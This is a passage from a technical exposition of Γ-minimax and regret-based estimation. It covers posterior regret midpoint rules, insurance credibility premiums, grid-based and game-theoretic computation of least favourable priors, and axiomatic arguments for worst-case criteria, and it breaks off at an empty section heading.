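Regret is the loss or risk of a choice minus that of the best choice under some benchmark. Two different benchmarks share the name.

Regret can be measured as the expected loss beyond that of a chooser who knows θ, as Lim and Park define it. Using regret instead of loss matters a great deal when the choice is between actions. Suppose a regulator's loss is −θ from approving a policy with effect θ and 0 from rejecting it, and θ could be anything from −1 to 1. A regulator who minimises the worst-case loss never approves, whatever the evidence, because any rule that sometimes approves has a positive expected loss at θ = −1. But never approving has a regret of 1 at θ = 1. If the study's estimate has a standard error of 1, approving after every positive estimate keeps the regret below about 0.17.

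In point estimation, a statistician who knows θ estimates it exactly and has no loss. Regret relative to that statistician therefore equals the risk, and minimising it gives the Γ-minimax estimator again.

The other benchmark is the Bayes estimator for the same prior, which knows π but not θ. The regret of δ under π is then

r(π,δ) − min over all estimators of r(π,·).

Engineers use a similar quantity. *On Regret of Parametric Mismatch in Minimum Mean Square Error Estimation* (2010) considers a receiver that must estimate the gain of a communication channel, and defines regret as the amount by which its squared error exceeds that of a receiver that knows the gain.

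With a single prior, the subtracted term is constant, so the Bayes estimator minimises both loss and regret. With several priors, the term differs between priors, which can change the worst prior and therefore the estimator.

### The range of variances

As before, Bx has a Bayes risk of B² + (1 − B)²t under the normal prior with variance t, and the smallest possible value is t/(1 + t). Subtracting and completing the square gives the regret

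(1 + t)·(B − t/(1 + t))².

For fixed B, the regret is a convex function of t, so it is largest at t = 0, where it is B², or at t = 3, where it is 4(B − 0.75)². Raising B increases the first and, up to 0.75, lowers the second, so the best B is 0.5, where the two are equal. The inspector therefore uses x/2, with a regret of 0.25 at both ends, instead of 0.75x, with a regret of 0.56 at t = 0 and none at t = 3.

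A nonlinear estimator can do even better, because the reading carries some information about t. To find it, we let the opponent draw t at random. The average regret is then the estimator's Bayes risk under the mixed prior minus a constant, so the inspector's best reply is the Bayes estimator for the mixture. Numerical integration gives a solution in which the opponent picks t = 0 with probability about 58% and t = 3 with probability about 42%. The Bayes estimator for this mixture estimates 0.26 from a reading of 1 and 2.98 from a reading of 4. Its regret is about 0.17 at t = 0 and t = 3, and lower between them.

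| Estimator | Bayes risk, t = 0 | Bayes risk, t = 1 | Bayes risk, t = 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75x (smallest worst-case loss) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| x/2 (smallest worst-case regret, linear) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bayes estimator for the mixture | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Best possible for each t | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

Despite its gain at small variances, x/2 has a Bayes risk of 1 at t = 3, no better than the plain reading. An inspector who needs to limit the error itself, perhaps because a bad estimate could let a dangerous part through, should prefer 0.75x. One who mainly wants to avoid wasting good records has more reason to minimise regret.

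### Regret after the data are seen

The inspector can also calculate regret after seeing the reading. The posterior regret of a guess a under a prior π is the posterior expected loss of a minus that of the Bayes estimate for π. An estimate is posterior regret Γ-minimax if it minimises the largest posterior regret over Γ.

Under squared error this estimate is the midpoint of the range of posterior means. To prove it, write m(π) for the posterior mean under π. The expected loss of a is the posterior variance plus (a − m(π))², and the expected loss of m(π) is the posterior variance alone, so the posterior regret is

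(a − m(π))².

Let L and U be the lowest and highest posterior means over the priors in Γ, both finite. The largest regret of an estimate a is the square of the larger of a − L and U − a. These two distances add up to U − L, so the larger is at least (U − L)/2, and it equals (U − L)/2 only when a = (L + U)/2.

Boratyńska (2008), in *Posterior Regret Γ-Minimax Estimation of Insurance Premium in Collective Risk Model*, credits the theorem to Zen and DasGupta (1993). The theorem makes the method easy to use because the statistician needs only two posterior means. The conditional Γ-minimax estimate also depends on the posterior variances.

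The midpoint rule is easy to use, but like the conditional criterion, it ignores how well each prior predicted the reading. In the variance example, the posterior means after a reading x run from 0 to 0.75x, so the estimate is 0.375x. A reading of 4 is almost impossible if every rod is nominal, yet the estimate is then 1.5, half the value of 3 given by the prior with t = 3. The rule minimises the largest regret for each reading, but it does not minimise the largest average regret over readings. On average, 0.375x has a regret of 0.14 at t = 0 and 0.56 at t = 3, so its largest regret is no smaller than that of 0.75x.

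### When the midpoint is itself a Bayes estimate

A statistician can defend the estimate as the posterior mean under some prior in Γ if the posterior means fill the whole interval between L and U. The two machines give only two posterior means, and neither equals the midpoint, x/2, so the estimate cannot be defended this way.

Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and Vidakovic (1995) gave two conditions, either of which ensures that some prior in Γ does give the midpoint. The first is that Γ is convex. Mixing two priors in gradually changing proportions then moves the posterior mean continuously from one value to the other, so it passes through every value between. The second is that a parameter indexes the priors, its possible values form a connected set such as an interval, and the prior changes continuously with it. Jafari Jozani and Jafari Tabrizi (2013) extended both conditions to other loss functions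 in *Intrinsic posterior regret gamma-minimax estimation for the exponential family of distributions*.

Either condition guarantees a suitable prior for each reading, but the prior may differ between readings. If Γ contains all mixtures of the two machines, x/2 is the Bayes estimate when the posterior probability of each machine is one half. This requires a prior probability for the long-cutting machine of 12% if the reading is 2 and 88% if it is −2, so no fixed prior probability for the machines makes x/2 the Bayes estimate at every reading.

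Zen and DasGupta ask in the title of their paper on the binomial proportion, *Estimating a binomial parameter: is robust Bayes real Bayes?* The answer is yes in the four-rod example. Suppose Γ contains the beta priors with both parameters equal to a, for a between 1 and 12, so their variances lie between 1/12 and 1/100. The posterior mean after x long rods is (x + a)/(4 + 2a). If all four rods are long, it ranges from 0.57 to 0.83, and the midpoint is 0.70. The beta prior with a ≈ 2.94 gives the midpoint for this and every other count. Minimising worst-case loss would give 0.83, the estimate under the most spread-out prior in the class.

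The matching prior still depends on the sample size, as least favourable priors can. With 100 rods, the midpoint is the Bayes estimate when a ≈ 6.0.

### Setting insurance premiums

Actuaries have taken up the midpoint rule because it fits the way they already set premiums. A credibility premium is a weighted average of a policyholder's own claims record and the average for the whole portfolio, with more weight on the record as the years accumulate. Suppose a driver's claims follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown yearly rate θ, and θ has a gamma prior with parameters a and b, so that the portfolio average is a/b. After t years with an average of x̄ claims, the posterior mean is

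(a + t·x̄)/(b + t) = Z·x̄ + (1 − Z)·a/b, with Z = t/(b + t).

This is the expected number of claims next year, which actuaries multiply by the average cost of a claim.

An actuary who is unsure of a or b gets a range of premiums. Gómez-Déniz (2009), in *Some Bayesian Credibility Premiums Obtained by Using Posterior Regret Γ-Minimax Methodology*, argues that a range is not enough, since a company has to charge one price, and works out the midpoint for several classes. If only a is uncertain, the premium uses the average of its two limits. If only b is uncertain, between b₁ and b₂, the premium keeps the same form with b replaced by

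[t(b₁ + b₂) + 2b₁b₂] / (2t + b₁ + b₂).

If the actuary is unsure of the portfolio average but sure of b, the midpoint of the possible averages takes the place of a/b.

For instance, let a = 2 and let b lie between 3 and 8. A driver with no claims in five years has an expected rate between 0.15 and 0.25, and the rule gives 0.20. The matching prior has b = 4.9. This value would be 4.5 after one year and 5.1 after ten, so here too the matching prior depends on the amount of data but not on the claims.

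Gómez-Déniz also compares these premiums with ordinary Bayes premiums, using a version of the premium with a safety loading, but the published figures do not follow from the formulas. When a lies between 1 and 3, the average of its limits is 2, which is also the value of a in the single prior, so the two premiums should be equal. For a driver with no claims in one year, the tables give 0.552 for the Bayes premium and 1.104 for the regret premium. The second figure is exactly double the first, probably because the calculation used the sum of the limits instead of their average.

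Boratyńska's examples show how much the choice of Γ matters. With an average claim of 100 and a driver who made two claims in three years, the single-prior premium is 19.1. Letting a run from 1 to 2 and b from 15 to 17 gives a midpoint of 18.6. Keeping the original prior with weight 0.9 and letting the other tenth be any distribution gives a midpoint of 35.4. That tenth can be concentrated on a high claim rate that fits this driver's record well, which raises the top of the range to about 52 and the midpoint with it. Boratyńska also considers a loss that penalises undercharging more than overcharging, which puts the estimate above the midpoint.

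### A choice that depends on the list

The main argument against regret is that removing an option nobody would choose can change the choice. Suppose again that the variance t is between 0 and 3, and that the available estimators are multiples of the reading x. The inspector chooses 0.5x. If the gauge's software cannot apply a multiplier below 0.4, 0.5x is still available, but the best available estimator at t = 0 is now 0.4x, with a Bayes risk of 0.16 instead of 0. The regret of Bx at t = 0 therefore falls from B² to B² − 0.16. Setting this equal to the regret at t = 3, which is still 4(B − 0.75)², gives B ≈ 0.56, so the inspector switches to 0.56x.

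Worst-case loss does not have this problem, because an estimator's largest Bayes risk does not depend on which other estimators are available. The minimax choice remains 0.75x whenever the software allows that estimator.

The benchmark chosen with knowledge of θ has the same weakness. Suppose the inspector knows only that θ² is at most 3. If the chooser who knows θ may guess anything, regret equals risk and the best multiple is 0.75x. If that chooser, like the inspector, may only multiply the reading, their lowest possible risk is θ²/(1 + θ²). The regret is then the earlier formula with θ² in place of t, and the best multiple drops to 0.5x. Lim and Park measure regret against the best rule in the feasible set, so a statistician who follows their definition has to justify that set as well as Γ.

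The objection is weaker when the statistician does not choose the list. For a normal mean, the set of all estimators is a natural list, as is the set of all real numbers for a guess made after seeing the data, so the objection largely does not apply to the midpoint rule. It is stronger when the statistician restricts the estimators for convenience, as in the linear calculation.

Jafari Jozani and Jafari Tabrizi note that the midpoint rule also depends on the scale. If one inspector estimates the average number of scratches per rod and another estimates its reciprocal, their answers generally won't be reciprocals of each other. Posterior means under a single prior have the same problem. To fix this, they measure loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distributions implied by the true parameter and by the estimate, and use a family of priors that does not depend on the scale.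 The estimates then agree on every scale, but they are no longer simple midpoints.

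## Computing the estimator

Almost every formula so far came from guessing a least favourable prior and checking that it forms a saddle point with its Bayes estimator. Guessing works when the risk has a simple shape, such as a quadratic in θ whose average depends only on two moments, but it fails in most other problems. For a normal mean on [−m, m], the formulas cover only m up to about 1.6. Qiu and Luedtke consider exact derivation typically intractable even for models with only a few parameters.

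Computing a Γ-minimax estimator requires finding the worst prior in Γ for each candidate estimator and searching for the candidate whose worst case is smallest. Noubiap and Seidel (2001), in *An Algorithm for Calculating Γ-Minimax Decision Rules under Generalized Moment Conditions*, explain that the search visits so many candidates that finding the worst prior exactly each time may take too long, but a rough approximation can lead the search to minimise the wrong quantity.

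### Putting the parameter on a grid

Noubiap and Seidel consider sets Γ that bound the averages of chosen functions of θ. They replace the range of θ with a finite grid of values θ₁, ..., θ_T, so that a prior becomes a list of T probabilities. For a fixed estimator δ, the opponent's problem is then to choose probabilities π₁, ..., π_T that maximise

π₁R(θ₁,δ) + ... + π_T R(θ_T,δ),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and each bounded average staying within its limits. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Some solution always puts its probability on few points, at most one more than the number of bounded averages.

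The problem of the four rods, where the proportion of long rods has mean ½ and variance at most 1/36 across lots, shows what a grid can get wrong. The Γ-minimax estimator was (x + 4)/12, with risk

R(θ,δ) = 1/144 + (5/12)(θ − ½)²

and a worst-case Bayes risk of 1/54, or about 0.0185. The grid {1/3, 1/2, 2/3} gives exactly this figure, because a prior with half its probability on each outer point has variance 1/36. On the grid {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}, no prior has a variance above 0.01, and the linear program gives only 0.011. Every prior that satisfies the constraints on a grid also belongs to Γ, so a grid can understate the worst case but never overstate it.

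The error matters more when the computer uses the grid to choose the estimator. On {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}, the least favourable prior puts half its probability on 0.4 and half on 0.6. Its Bayes estimator stays close to ½ and is only 0.57 when all four rods are long. The estimator's worst-case risk is 0.0086 on the grid but 0.022 over the whole of Γ, where (x + 4)/12 has a lower worst-case risk.

Sometimes no prior on the grid satisfies the constraints. If the inspector knew that the variance was exactly 1/36, the opponent would have no prior to choose on the grid {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}. Noubiap and Seidel give an extreme example in which refining the grid never helps. Γ requires the average distance between θ and some value θ₀ to be zero, so its only member is the prior that puts all its probability on θ₀. If θ₀ is 1/3 and the grids divide the interval from 0 to 1 into tenths, then hundredths, then thousandths,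 and so on, none of them contains θ₀.

A good starting grid avoids this problem. When the mean and variance are fixed, three points are enough if some prior with positive probability on all three satisfies the constraints. The points 0, ½ and 1 meet this condition, with probabilities 1/18, 8/9 and 1/18. Noubiap and Seidel show that, from such a start, the worst case on the grid converges to the true worst case as the grid becomes finer.

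Their proof assumes a bounded range for θ, and cutting off an unbounded range can change the answer. Suppose the inspector knows only that the departures average zero. The opponent can place nearly all the rods at any value and balance them with a tiny share of rods very far away on the other side. The constraint therefore has no effect, and the plain reading x remains Γ-minimax. A grid from −5 to 5 excludes the distant rods, so the computed estimator would appear to benefit from knowing the average, by an amount that depends on where the grid ends.

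### Refining the grid and discarding rules

Noubiap and Seidel designed their algorithm for rules with a discrete part and a continuous part. In Wald's problem of accepting or rejecting a lot, these are the sample size and the cut-off for rejection. The algorithm works as follows:

1. On a coarse grid, find the best cut-off for every sample size and record its worst-case risk, including the cost of sampling.
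2. Refine the grid and repeat the calculation only for the sample size that came out best.
3. Skip every sample size whose recorded figure is already at least as high as this new one. A finer grid can only raise a worst case, so none of them can win this round.
4. Repeat the calculation for the remaining sample sizes, take the best, and go back to step 2 until the figure barely changes.

For some types of prior information, this elimination cut the computing time from several hours to a few minutes. Another application was choosing doses for an experiment with 14 subjects, who could be allocated in 127 ways. A first grid of 140 × 140 parameter values usually eliminated all but one or three of these allocations.

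A figure that has stopped changing doesn't prove that the rule is optimal, so the algorithm ends by calculating the candidate's worst case over the whole of Γ. This calculation uses a curve that lies above the risk. Let g₁, ..., g_r be the functions whose averages Γ fixes at c₁, ..., c_r, and suppose that some numbers s₀, ..., s_r satisfy

R(θ,δ) ≤ s₀ + s₁g₁(θ) + ... + s_r g_r(θ) for every θ.

Averaging both sides over any prior in Γ shows that the Bayes risk is at most s₀ + s₁c₁ + ... + s_r c_r. If Γ only sets upper limits on the averages, the bound still holds provided s₁, ..., s_r are nonnegative. The lowest bound over all such curves equals the worst-case Bayes risk when some prior satisfies the constraints. The risk of (x + 4)/12 is itself a curve of this form, and replacing (θ − ½)² with 1/36 gives 1/144 + 5/432 = 1/54.

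The computer finds the lowest curve by solving the problem on a finite set of values of θ, adding the θ at which the risk exceeds the curve most, and repeating. Finding this θ is easy when θ has one or two dimensions and difficult when it has many.

The candidate's worst case on the grid is a lower bound on the Γ-minimax risk, so the candidate is Γ-minimax if its true worst case equals that bound.

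Noubiap and Seidel applied the algorithm to lots in which the break-even share of defective items was 5%. Without prior information, the best plan sampled 17 items. When they fixed the first four moments of the prior and the typical share of defectives was below about 4% or above 6%, the best plan was to accept or reject the lot without sampling.

If the data can take only finitely many values, one program can handle both the estimator and the opponent. With four rods, an estimator is just a list of five guesses, one for each possible count. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses this approach for ordinary minimax estimation. Its program minimises a number t, subject to the risk in each possible state being at most t. The risk is a convex function of the guesses, so the program has no false minima. The same idea extends to Γ-minimax estimation by replacing t with the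 curve. For the four rods, the program would minimise s₀ + s₂/36 subject to

R(θ,δ) ≤ s₀ + s₁(θ − ½) + s₂(θ − ½)² at every grid point,

with s₂ at least zero. It has only eight unknowns: the five guesses and the three coefficients.

### Models that no short list of parameters describes

Qiu and Luedtke needed a method for much larger problems. In their main example, a researcher has sorted 100 observations into categories, such as species, and wants to predict how many new categories will appear among 200 more. The unknown is a distribution, consisting of the number of categories and the share of each, and every grid point is one such distribution. Γ can still bound averages, such as the expected number of new categories.

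Most randomly chosen distributions would be useless as grid points, because a new point changes the estimator only if the least favourable prior puts probability on it. Qiu and Luedtke therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo to look for distributions that fit the prior information and under which the current estimator has a high risk. This method is a random walk that visits points with frequency proportional to a chosen function, here the current estimator's risk multiplied by a score for how well the distribution fits the prior information. At each step, the computer proposes a slightly different distribution and is more likely to move to it if the function's value there is high. In the main example, the first grid had 2,000 distributions and each refinement added 1,000 more.

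The estimator is a neural network, a function with many adjustable coefficients. To train it, the computer simulates data from the grid distributions, estimates the network's risk under each, and solves the linear program for the worst prior on the grid. It then simulates new data and changes the coefficients slightly to reduce the Bayes risk under that prior. It repeats these steps thousands of times.

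Qiu and Luedtke prove that, with suitable settings, this procedure has a high probability of coming close to a local minimum of the worst-case risk on the grid. No small change to the coefficients improves on a local minimum, but a quite different network might. To make a poor local minimum less likely, they include an existing estimator in the network and start with all the weight on it, so that training begins from a sensible rule. Another option is to fix the inner coefficients at random and train only the last layer. The worst-case risk is then convex in the remaining coefficients, so any local minimum is the lowest value among networks with those inner coefficients.

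Qiu and Luedtke also prove that the worst-case risk on the grid rises to the true Γ-minimax risk as the grid becomes finer, under conditions that exclude cases like the missing θ₀. Their rule for when to stop refining the grid is weaker than Noubiap and Seidel's final check. It stops when adding points hardly raises the worst-case risk, which can also happen because the added points were badly chosen. They acknowledge this and leave a better rule to future work.

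Qiu and Luedtke tested the method on a problem with a known answer, estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 from ten observations when the prior mean is 0.3. The exact estimator is 0.072 + 0.760 times the sample mean. Training a linear estimator gave coefficients of 0.072 and 0.763, and a network that started from the sample mean gave 0.071 and 0.767. A network with random starting coefficients also reached the optimal Bayes risk of 0.012. This was an easy test because they filled the first grid with distributions that take only the values 0 and 1, which they knew to be the hardest for linear estimators.

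### Where prior information paid off

For the prediction of new categories, Qiu and Luedtke treated a survey of 1,088 observations in 188 categories as the true population. After a sample of 100, the next 200 observations contain 48.02 new categories on average. Qiu and Luedtke compared their estimator with those published by Shen and colleagues in 2003 and Orlitsky and colleagues in 2016, which had risks of 146 and 265 in this population.

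The strong prior information put the prior mean of the expected number of new categories between 45 and 50 and gave at least 95% probability to the range from 40 to 55. The weak version used 40 to 55 for the mean and 30 to 65 for the range, and the version with almost no information used 35 to 60 and 20 to 75.

| Prior information | Γ-minimax, true population | Γ-minimax, worst prior found | Shen and colleagues, worst prior found | Orlitsky and colleagues, worst prior found |
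|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 22 | 36 | 179 | 300 |
| Weak | 56 | 85 | 142 | 252 |
| Almost none | 76 | 108 | 119 | 220 |

In the true population, a risk of 22 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 categories, compared with 12 for the better existing estimator. Some of this gain comes from the design of the experiment. All three versions of the prior information are centred on 47.5, almost exactly the true value, and Qiu and Luedtke did not test incorrect information. Even the version meant to contain almost no information is quite informative. Under the worst prior the computer found, the advantage over the estimator of Shen and colleagues is smaller, with a risk of 108 against 119.

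They also predicted how many new categories another 2,000 observations would add to the full survey. The Γ-minimax predictions rose from 51 to 53 to 56 as the information became weaker, because weaker information allows distributions with many rare categories. The two existing estimators gave 51 and 72. The true number is unknown, so this comparison can't show which estimator is best.

The gains were much smaller for estimating the Shannon entropy of the categories. An estimator published by Jiao and colleagues in 2015 already achieves the best possible rate of convergence, and its risk was 0.041. The Γ-minimax estimators had risks of 0.033, 0.040 and 0.046 with strong, weak and almost no information, so the last was slightly worse than the existing estimator. Training started from the existing estimator and barely changed it, as the final layer of all three networks still gave it a coefficient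 of about 0.95. On the full survey, all the estimates lay between 4.708 and 4.716.

These results suggest that the method is worth the effort mainly when the data alone provide little information about the answer, as when predicting the results of a second sample twice as large as the first.

### Solving the game by repeated play

Gradient methods need a risk that changes smoothly with the estimator's coefficients. Where it doesn't, Qiu and Luedtke use fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951 for games in general. The two players play many rounds, and in each round both choose the best reply to the average of the other's past choices.

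The two machines show how this works. The inspector starts with (x + 1)/2, the best estimator for the long-cutting machine, and the opponent replies with the short-cutting one. The inspector's best reply to that is (x − 1)/2. The inspector's average estimator is now x/2, which does equally badly on both machines, so suppose that the opponent chooses the long-cutting one this time. The opponent has now used each machine once, and the best reply to an equal mixture is x/2 + ½·tanh(x/2). The average of the inspector's three estimators is

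x/2 + (1/6)·tanh(x/2).

Its worst-case Bayes risk, about 0.70, is an upper bound on the Γ-minimax risk. The Bayes risk of the inspector's last reply, 0.66, is a lower bound. In this example the opponent's average reaches the least favourable prior after two rounds, which is unusual. The inspector's average estimator takes many more rounds to reach the optimum, because the poor early choices lose weight in the average only gradually.

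Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play solves any game in which both players have finitely many options. Qiu and Luedtke extend the proof to infinitely many estimators, provided that the replies stay within a compact set. On a fixed grid, the two bounds converge to each other, so the worst-case risk of the average estimator converges to the Γ-minimax risk for the grid. This is a stronger guarantee than convergence to a local minimum, but the computer must find a complete Bayes estimator in each round. This was too slow for the networks in their test, so they used fictitious play only for linear estimators, where it recovered the exact coefficients.

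In *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, Guggenberger and Huang (2025) use the same idea to choose between two medical treatments after trials of unequal size. They put the possible recovery rates on a grid and avoid recalculating the regret of every treatment rule in every round.

### A method that says when to stop

Robinson's theorem doesn't tell the user how many rounds are enough. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, replace fictitious play with an algorithm called Hedge, which computer scientists developed for repeated decisions. The statistician lists I candidate rules, chooses a tolerance ε, and finds a number M that no rule's risk exceeds. Every rule starts with weight 1, and each round has three steps:

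1. Divide the weights by their total, to get the probabilities with which the statistician mixes the rules.
2. Find the prior in Γ that is worst for this mixture.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−ηr), where r is the rule's Bayes risk under that prior and η = ε/M².

Rules that do badly against the opponent's latest prior lose weight, and the final answer averages the probabilities over all rounds. After

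2M² ln(I)/ε²

rounds, rounded up, the worst-case risk of this average is at most ε above that of the best possible mixture of the listed rules. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds, but a longer list costs little. Going from 501 rules to a million roughly doubles the number of rounds, although each round then takes longer. No method that uses the same kind of information can guarantee a much smaller number of rounds in general. In practice the user can often stop sooner, by tracking the lower and upper bounds and stopping when they are within ε of each other.

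Aradillas Fernández and colleagues test the algorithm on the earlier treatment problem with Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors, but let the target effect differ from the study effect by up to 3 instead of 1. The second step is easy with this set, because it only requires comparing the two ends of the target effect's range for each of the two study effects. The list has 501 rules, each of which treats everyone if the estimate is above a cut-off, and the cut-offs range from −3 to 3.

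With M about 4.25 and a tolerance of 0.15, the formula gives 9,974 rounds, which took 0.07 seconds to run. A random mixture of cut-offs has the same expected regret as treating a fraction of the population. In the computed rule, this fraction rises steadily from 0 at an estimate of about −3 to 1 at about 3, and the exact solution has almost the same shape. The worst-case regret was only 0.00005 above the optimum, far less than the guaranteed limit of 0.15.

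The second step is harder for most other sets of priors. If Γ is defined by bounds on averages, the linear program on a grid can do it. The answer can be approximate, because an error of at most δ in each round adds at most δ to the final tolerance.

Statisticians can also run the algorithm for the opponent, by weighting priors instead of rules and raising the weight of those under which the estimator does badly. Econometricians commonly search for a nearly least favourable prior on a grid and report its Bayes rule. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that this can fail. In a version of the treatment problem with no prior information, the smallest possible worst-case regret is 1.5. Their algorithm found a prior whose minimum Bayes risk was 1.45, which is within the tolerance of 0.15 from that value. That prior's Bayes rule treats everyone when the estimate is positive, and has a worst-case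 regret of 1.74.

The rule fails because every rule is Bayes under the exact least favourable prior in this problem, as in the guessing problem with two equally likely outcomes. A prior close to the least favourable one may therefore have a poor Bayes rule. Giving equal weight to the Bayes rules from all the rounds, instead of using the Bayes rule for the average prior, restores the guarantee.

### The bounded normal mean

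This failure does not occur for the normal mean under squared error, because each prior has only one Bayes estimator. Montiel Olea and Zubova use this uniqueness to compute the minimax estimator for departures between −m and m.

Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities on an evenly spaced grid. In each round it computes the posterior mean under the current prior, simulates one gauge reading for each grid point, and multiplies each point's weight by the exponential of a small multiple of its squared error. One simulated reading is a very noisy measure of risk, but the noise averages out over many rounds. The final prior is the average of the priors from all rounds, and the estimator is its posterior mean. They prove that the prior and the estimator both converge to the exact ones as the tolerance shrinks, which earlier papers on computing this estimator had not shown.

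They also give explicit formulas for the grid size and number of rounds. At m = 1, the formulas give 141 points and about 63,000 rounds, which take about 3 seconds. At m = 3, they give 1,301 points and 2.3 million rounds, which take about 2 hours. The computation therefore takes longest for very wide intervals, where a nonlinear rule gains little. With a limit of five minutes, the computed estimator stopped beating the linear rule at about m = 3, and with fifteen minutes, at about m = 3.3.

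The formulas give a conservative number of rounds but a loose tolerance. At m = 1 the recommended tolerance is 0.1, while the risk of the simple rule x/2 is only 0.05 above the minimax risk. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't show that the computed estimator improves on x/2. Comparing the lower bound from the computed prior with the upper bound from the estimator gives stronger evidence.

The largest risk might occur between two grid points, so Montiel Olea and Zubova prove that the risk changes by at most 3m² + 4m per unit of θ, which is 7 at m = 1. They evaluate the risk at 200,000 points spaced 0.00001 apart, so the risk between two neighbouring points is less than 0.0001 above the larger of the risks at those points. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (2026) brackets the same minimax risk in this way and also widens the bracket to allow for errors in the numerical integration.

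The same approach works for any Γ that consists of all the mixtures of a list of priors, because the weights can apply to priors as well as to single values of θ. For symmetric priors with a single peak, the list contains the uniform distributions on [−z, z]. For the contamination class, it contains, for each possible θ, the chosen prior π₀ mixed with a point mass at θ. If the list is finite and the risk has a known upper limit, the guarantee of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applies. Sets that bound averages, such as the mean or the probability of an interval, have no such short list, so the linear program remains the natural tool.

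## Arguments for and against guarding against the worst prior

Most Bayesians would rather use a single prior than a set of them. Some philosophers and statisticians accept sets of priors but object to judging estimators by the worst prior in the set, while minimax statisticians distrust any set that leaves priors out. The most developed argument for Γ-minimax estimation comes from economic theory.

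### Axioms for the worst case

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person names an urn and a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn. No single probability explains this, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

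Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the second urn to form one prior. They consider several and value each bet by its lowest expected utility. In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from six axioms about how a person ranks options. An option gives an outcome for every state of the world, and the person can mix options by drawing lots. For the inspector, the state is θ, an option is an estimator δ, and its outcome is the risk R(θ,δ), so the rule becomes Γ-minimax. In plain words, the axioms are:

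1. The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. If f is better than g and g is better than h, a lottery that almost always gives f and otherwise h is still better than g, and one that almost always gives h is still worse.
3. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
4. Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which is better (certainty-independence).
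5. If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. The person is not indifferent between all options.

A person's rankings satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the worst-case rule reproduces them for some utility function and some closed convex set of priors. The sixth axiom makes the set of priors unique.

The Bayesian axiom of independence requires a ranking to survive mixing with any third option, and the fourth axiom weakens this by requiring it only for sure options. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence ignores hedging. For the inspector with two machines, the estimators (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2 each have a worst-case Bayes risk of 1.5, so they rank equally. Independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than using either one, but the coin toss hedges between the machines, with a Bayes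 risk of 1 under both. The plain reading x has the same risk for every rod, so it corresponds to a sure outcome. Tossing a coin between x and another estimator averages that estimator's worst-case Bayes risk with 1, so mixing two estimators with x in this way never reverses their ranking.

Stoye (2011) provides common axioms for the main criteria in statistical decision theory, with Bayesianism as a backdrop. The setting is a person who faces several possible models and has no probabilities for them. A statistician can compare the criteria by the axioms each one gives up.

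The theorem gives Γ-minimax only limited support. A Bayesian with a single prior also satisfies all six axioms, so they permit a large set of priors but don't require one. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that the available information is not part of the model. The set in the theorem describes how a person chooses, and the axioms don't require it to be the set of all priors that fit the records. An inspector needs a separate argument for building Γ that way.

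Scholars also dispute whether the fifth axiom is rational or only describes a common habit. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to missing information. Nehring instead proposes aiming for choices that hold up across the plausible priors, even if the choice then depends on which options are available, as it does when one minimises regret.

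### A prior over the priors

A Bayesian can treat uncertainty about the prior like any other uncertainty, by giving each prior in Γ a weight. The weighted mixture is itself a single prior, called a hierarchical prior. *Choice of Hierarchical Priors* studies the most common version for normal data, in which the unknown means have a normal prior whose centre and variance have priors of their own.

Suppose again that the departures are normal with mean 0 and a variance t between 0 and 3. A Bayesian who treats every value of t as equally likely expects t to be 1.5, so the best multiple of the reading is 0.6x. The Γ-minimax estimator, 0.75x, has lower risk than 0.6x only if t is above about 2.08, so guarding against the worst prior raises the risk over more than two thirds of the range.

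The usual reply is that choosing the weights requires knowledge the inspector doesn't have. Treating every standard deviation from 0 to √3 as equally likely seems just as neutral, but it gives an expected variance of 1 and makes 0.5x the best multiple. The inspector can't use the records to choose between the two weightings, and a prior over the second-stage priors would raise the same question again. In practice, statisticians often choose second-stage priors for their effect on risk. *Choice of Hierarchical Priors* looks for priors "on the boundary of admissibility", roughly those that are as spread out as possible without producing an estimator that another one beats.

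This reply works well for one rod but badly for many. Suppose the inspector measures 1,000 rods that share the same t, and the average squared reading is 1.1. Gauge error contributes 1 to this average, so t is close to 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.05. Almost any second-stage prior then gives an estimate near 0.09x, with a risk of about 0.09 per rod. The Γ-minimax estimator is still 0.75x, with a risk of 0.57, because no other estimator has a Bayes risk as low as 0.75 at t = 3. A hierarchical estimator would be almost as good at t = 3, since the inspector could estimate the high variance from the readings. The Γ-minimax estimator therefore improves the worst case very little and has about six times the risk at t = 0.1, so an inspector with many rods should use a hierarchical prior or minimise regret.

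Another option is to choose the prior from the data by Good's type II maximum likelihood rule, which Berger and Berliner study for the contamination class. With the normal prior of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the rule puts the unrestricted tenth of the probability exactly at the reading. Readings of 1, 3 and 10 then give estimates of 0.58, 2.40 and 10.00. The estimate stays near x/2 for ordinary readings and approaches x for extreme ones, without considering a worst case. The drawback is that the prior changes with every reading, so it cannot represent what the inspector believed beforehand.

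### Adopting the least favourable prior

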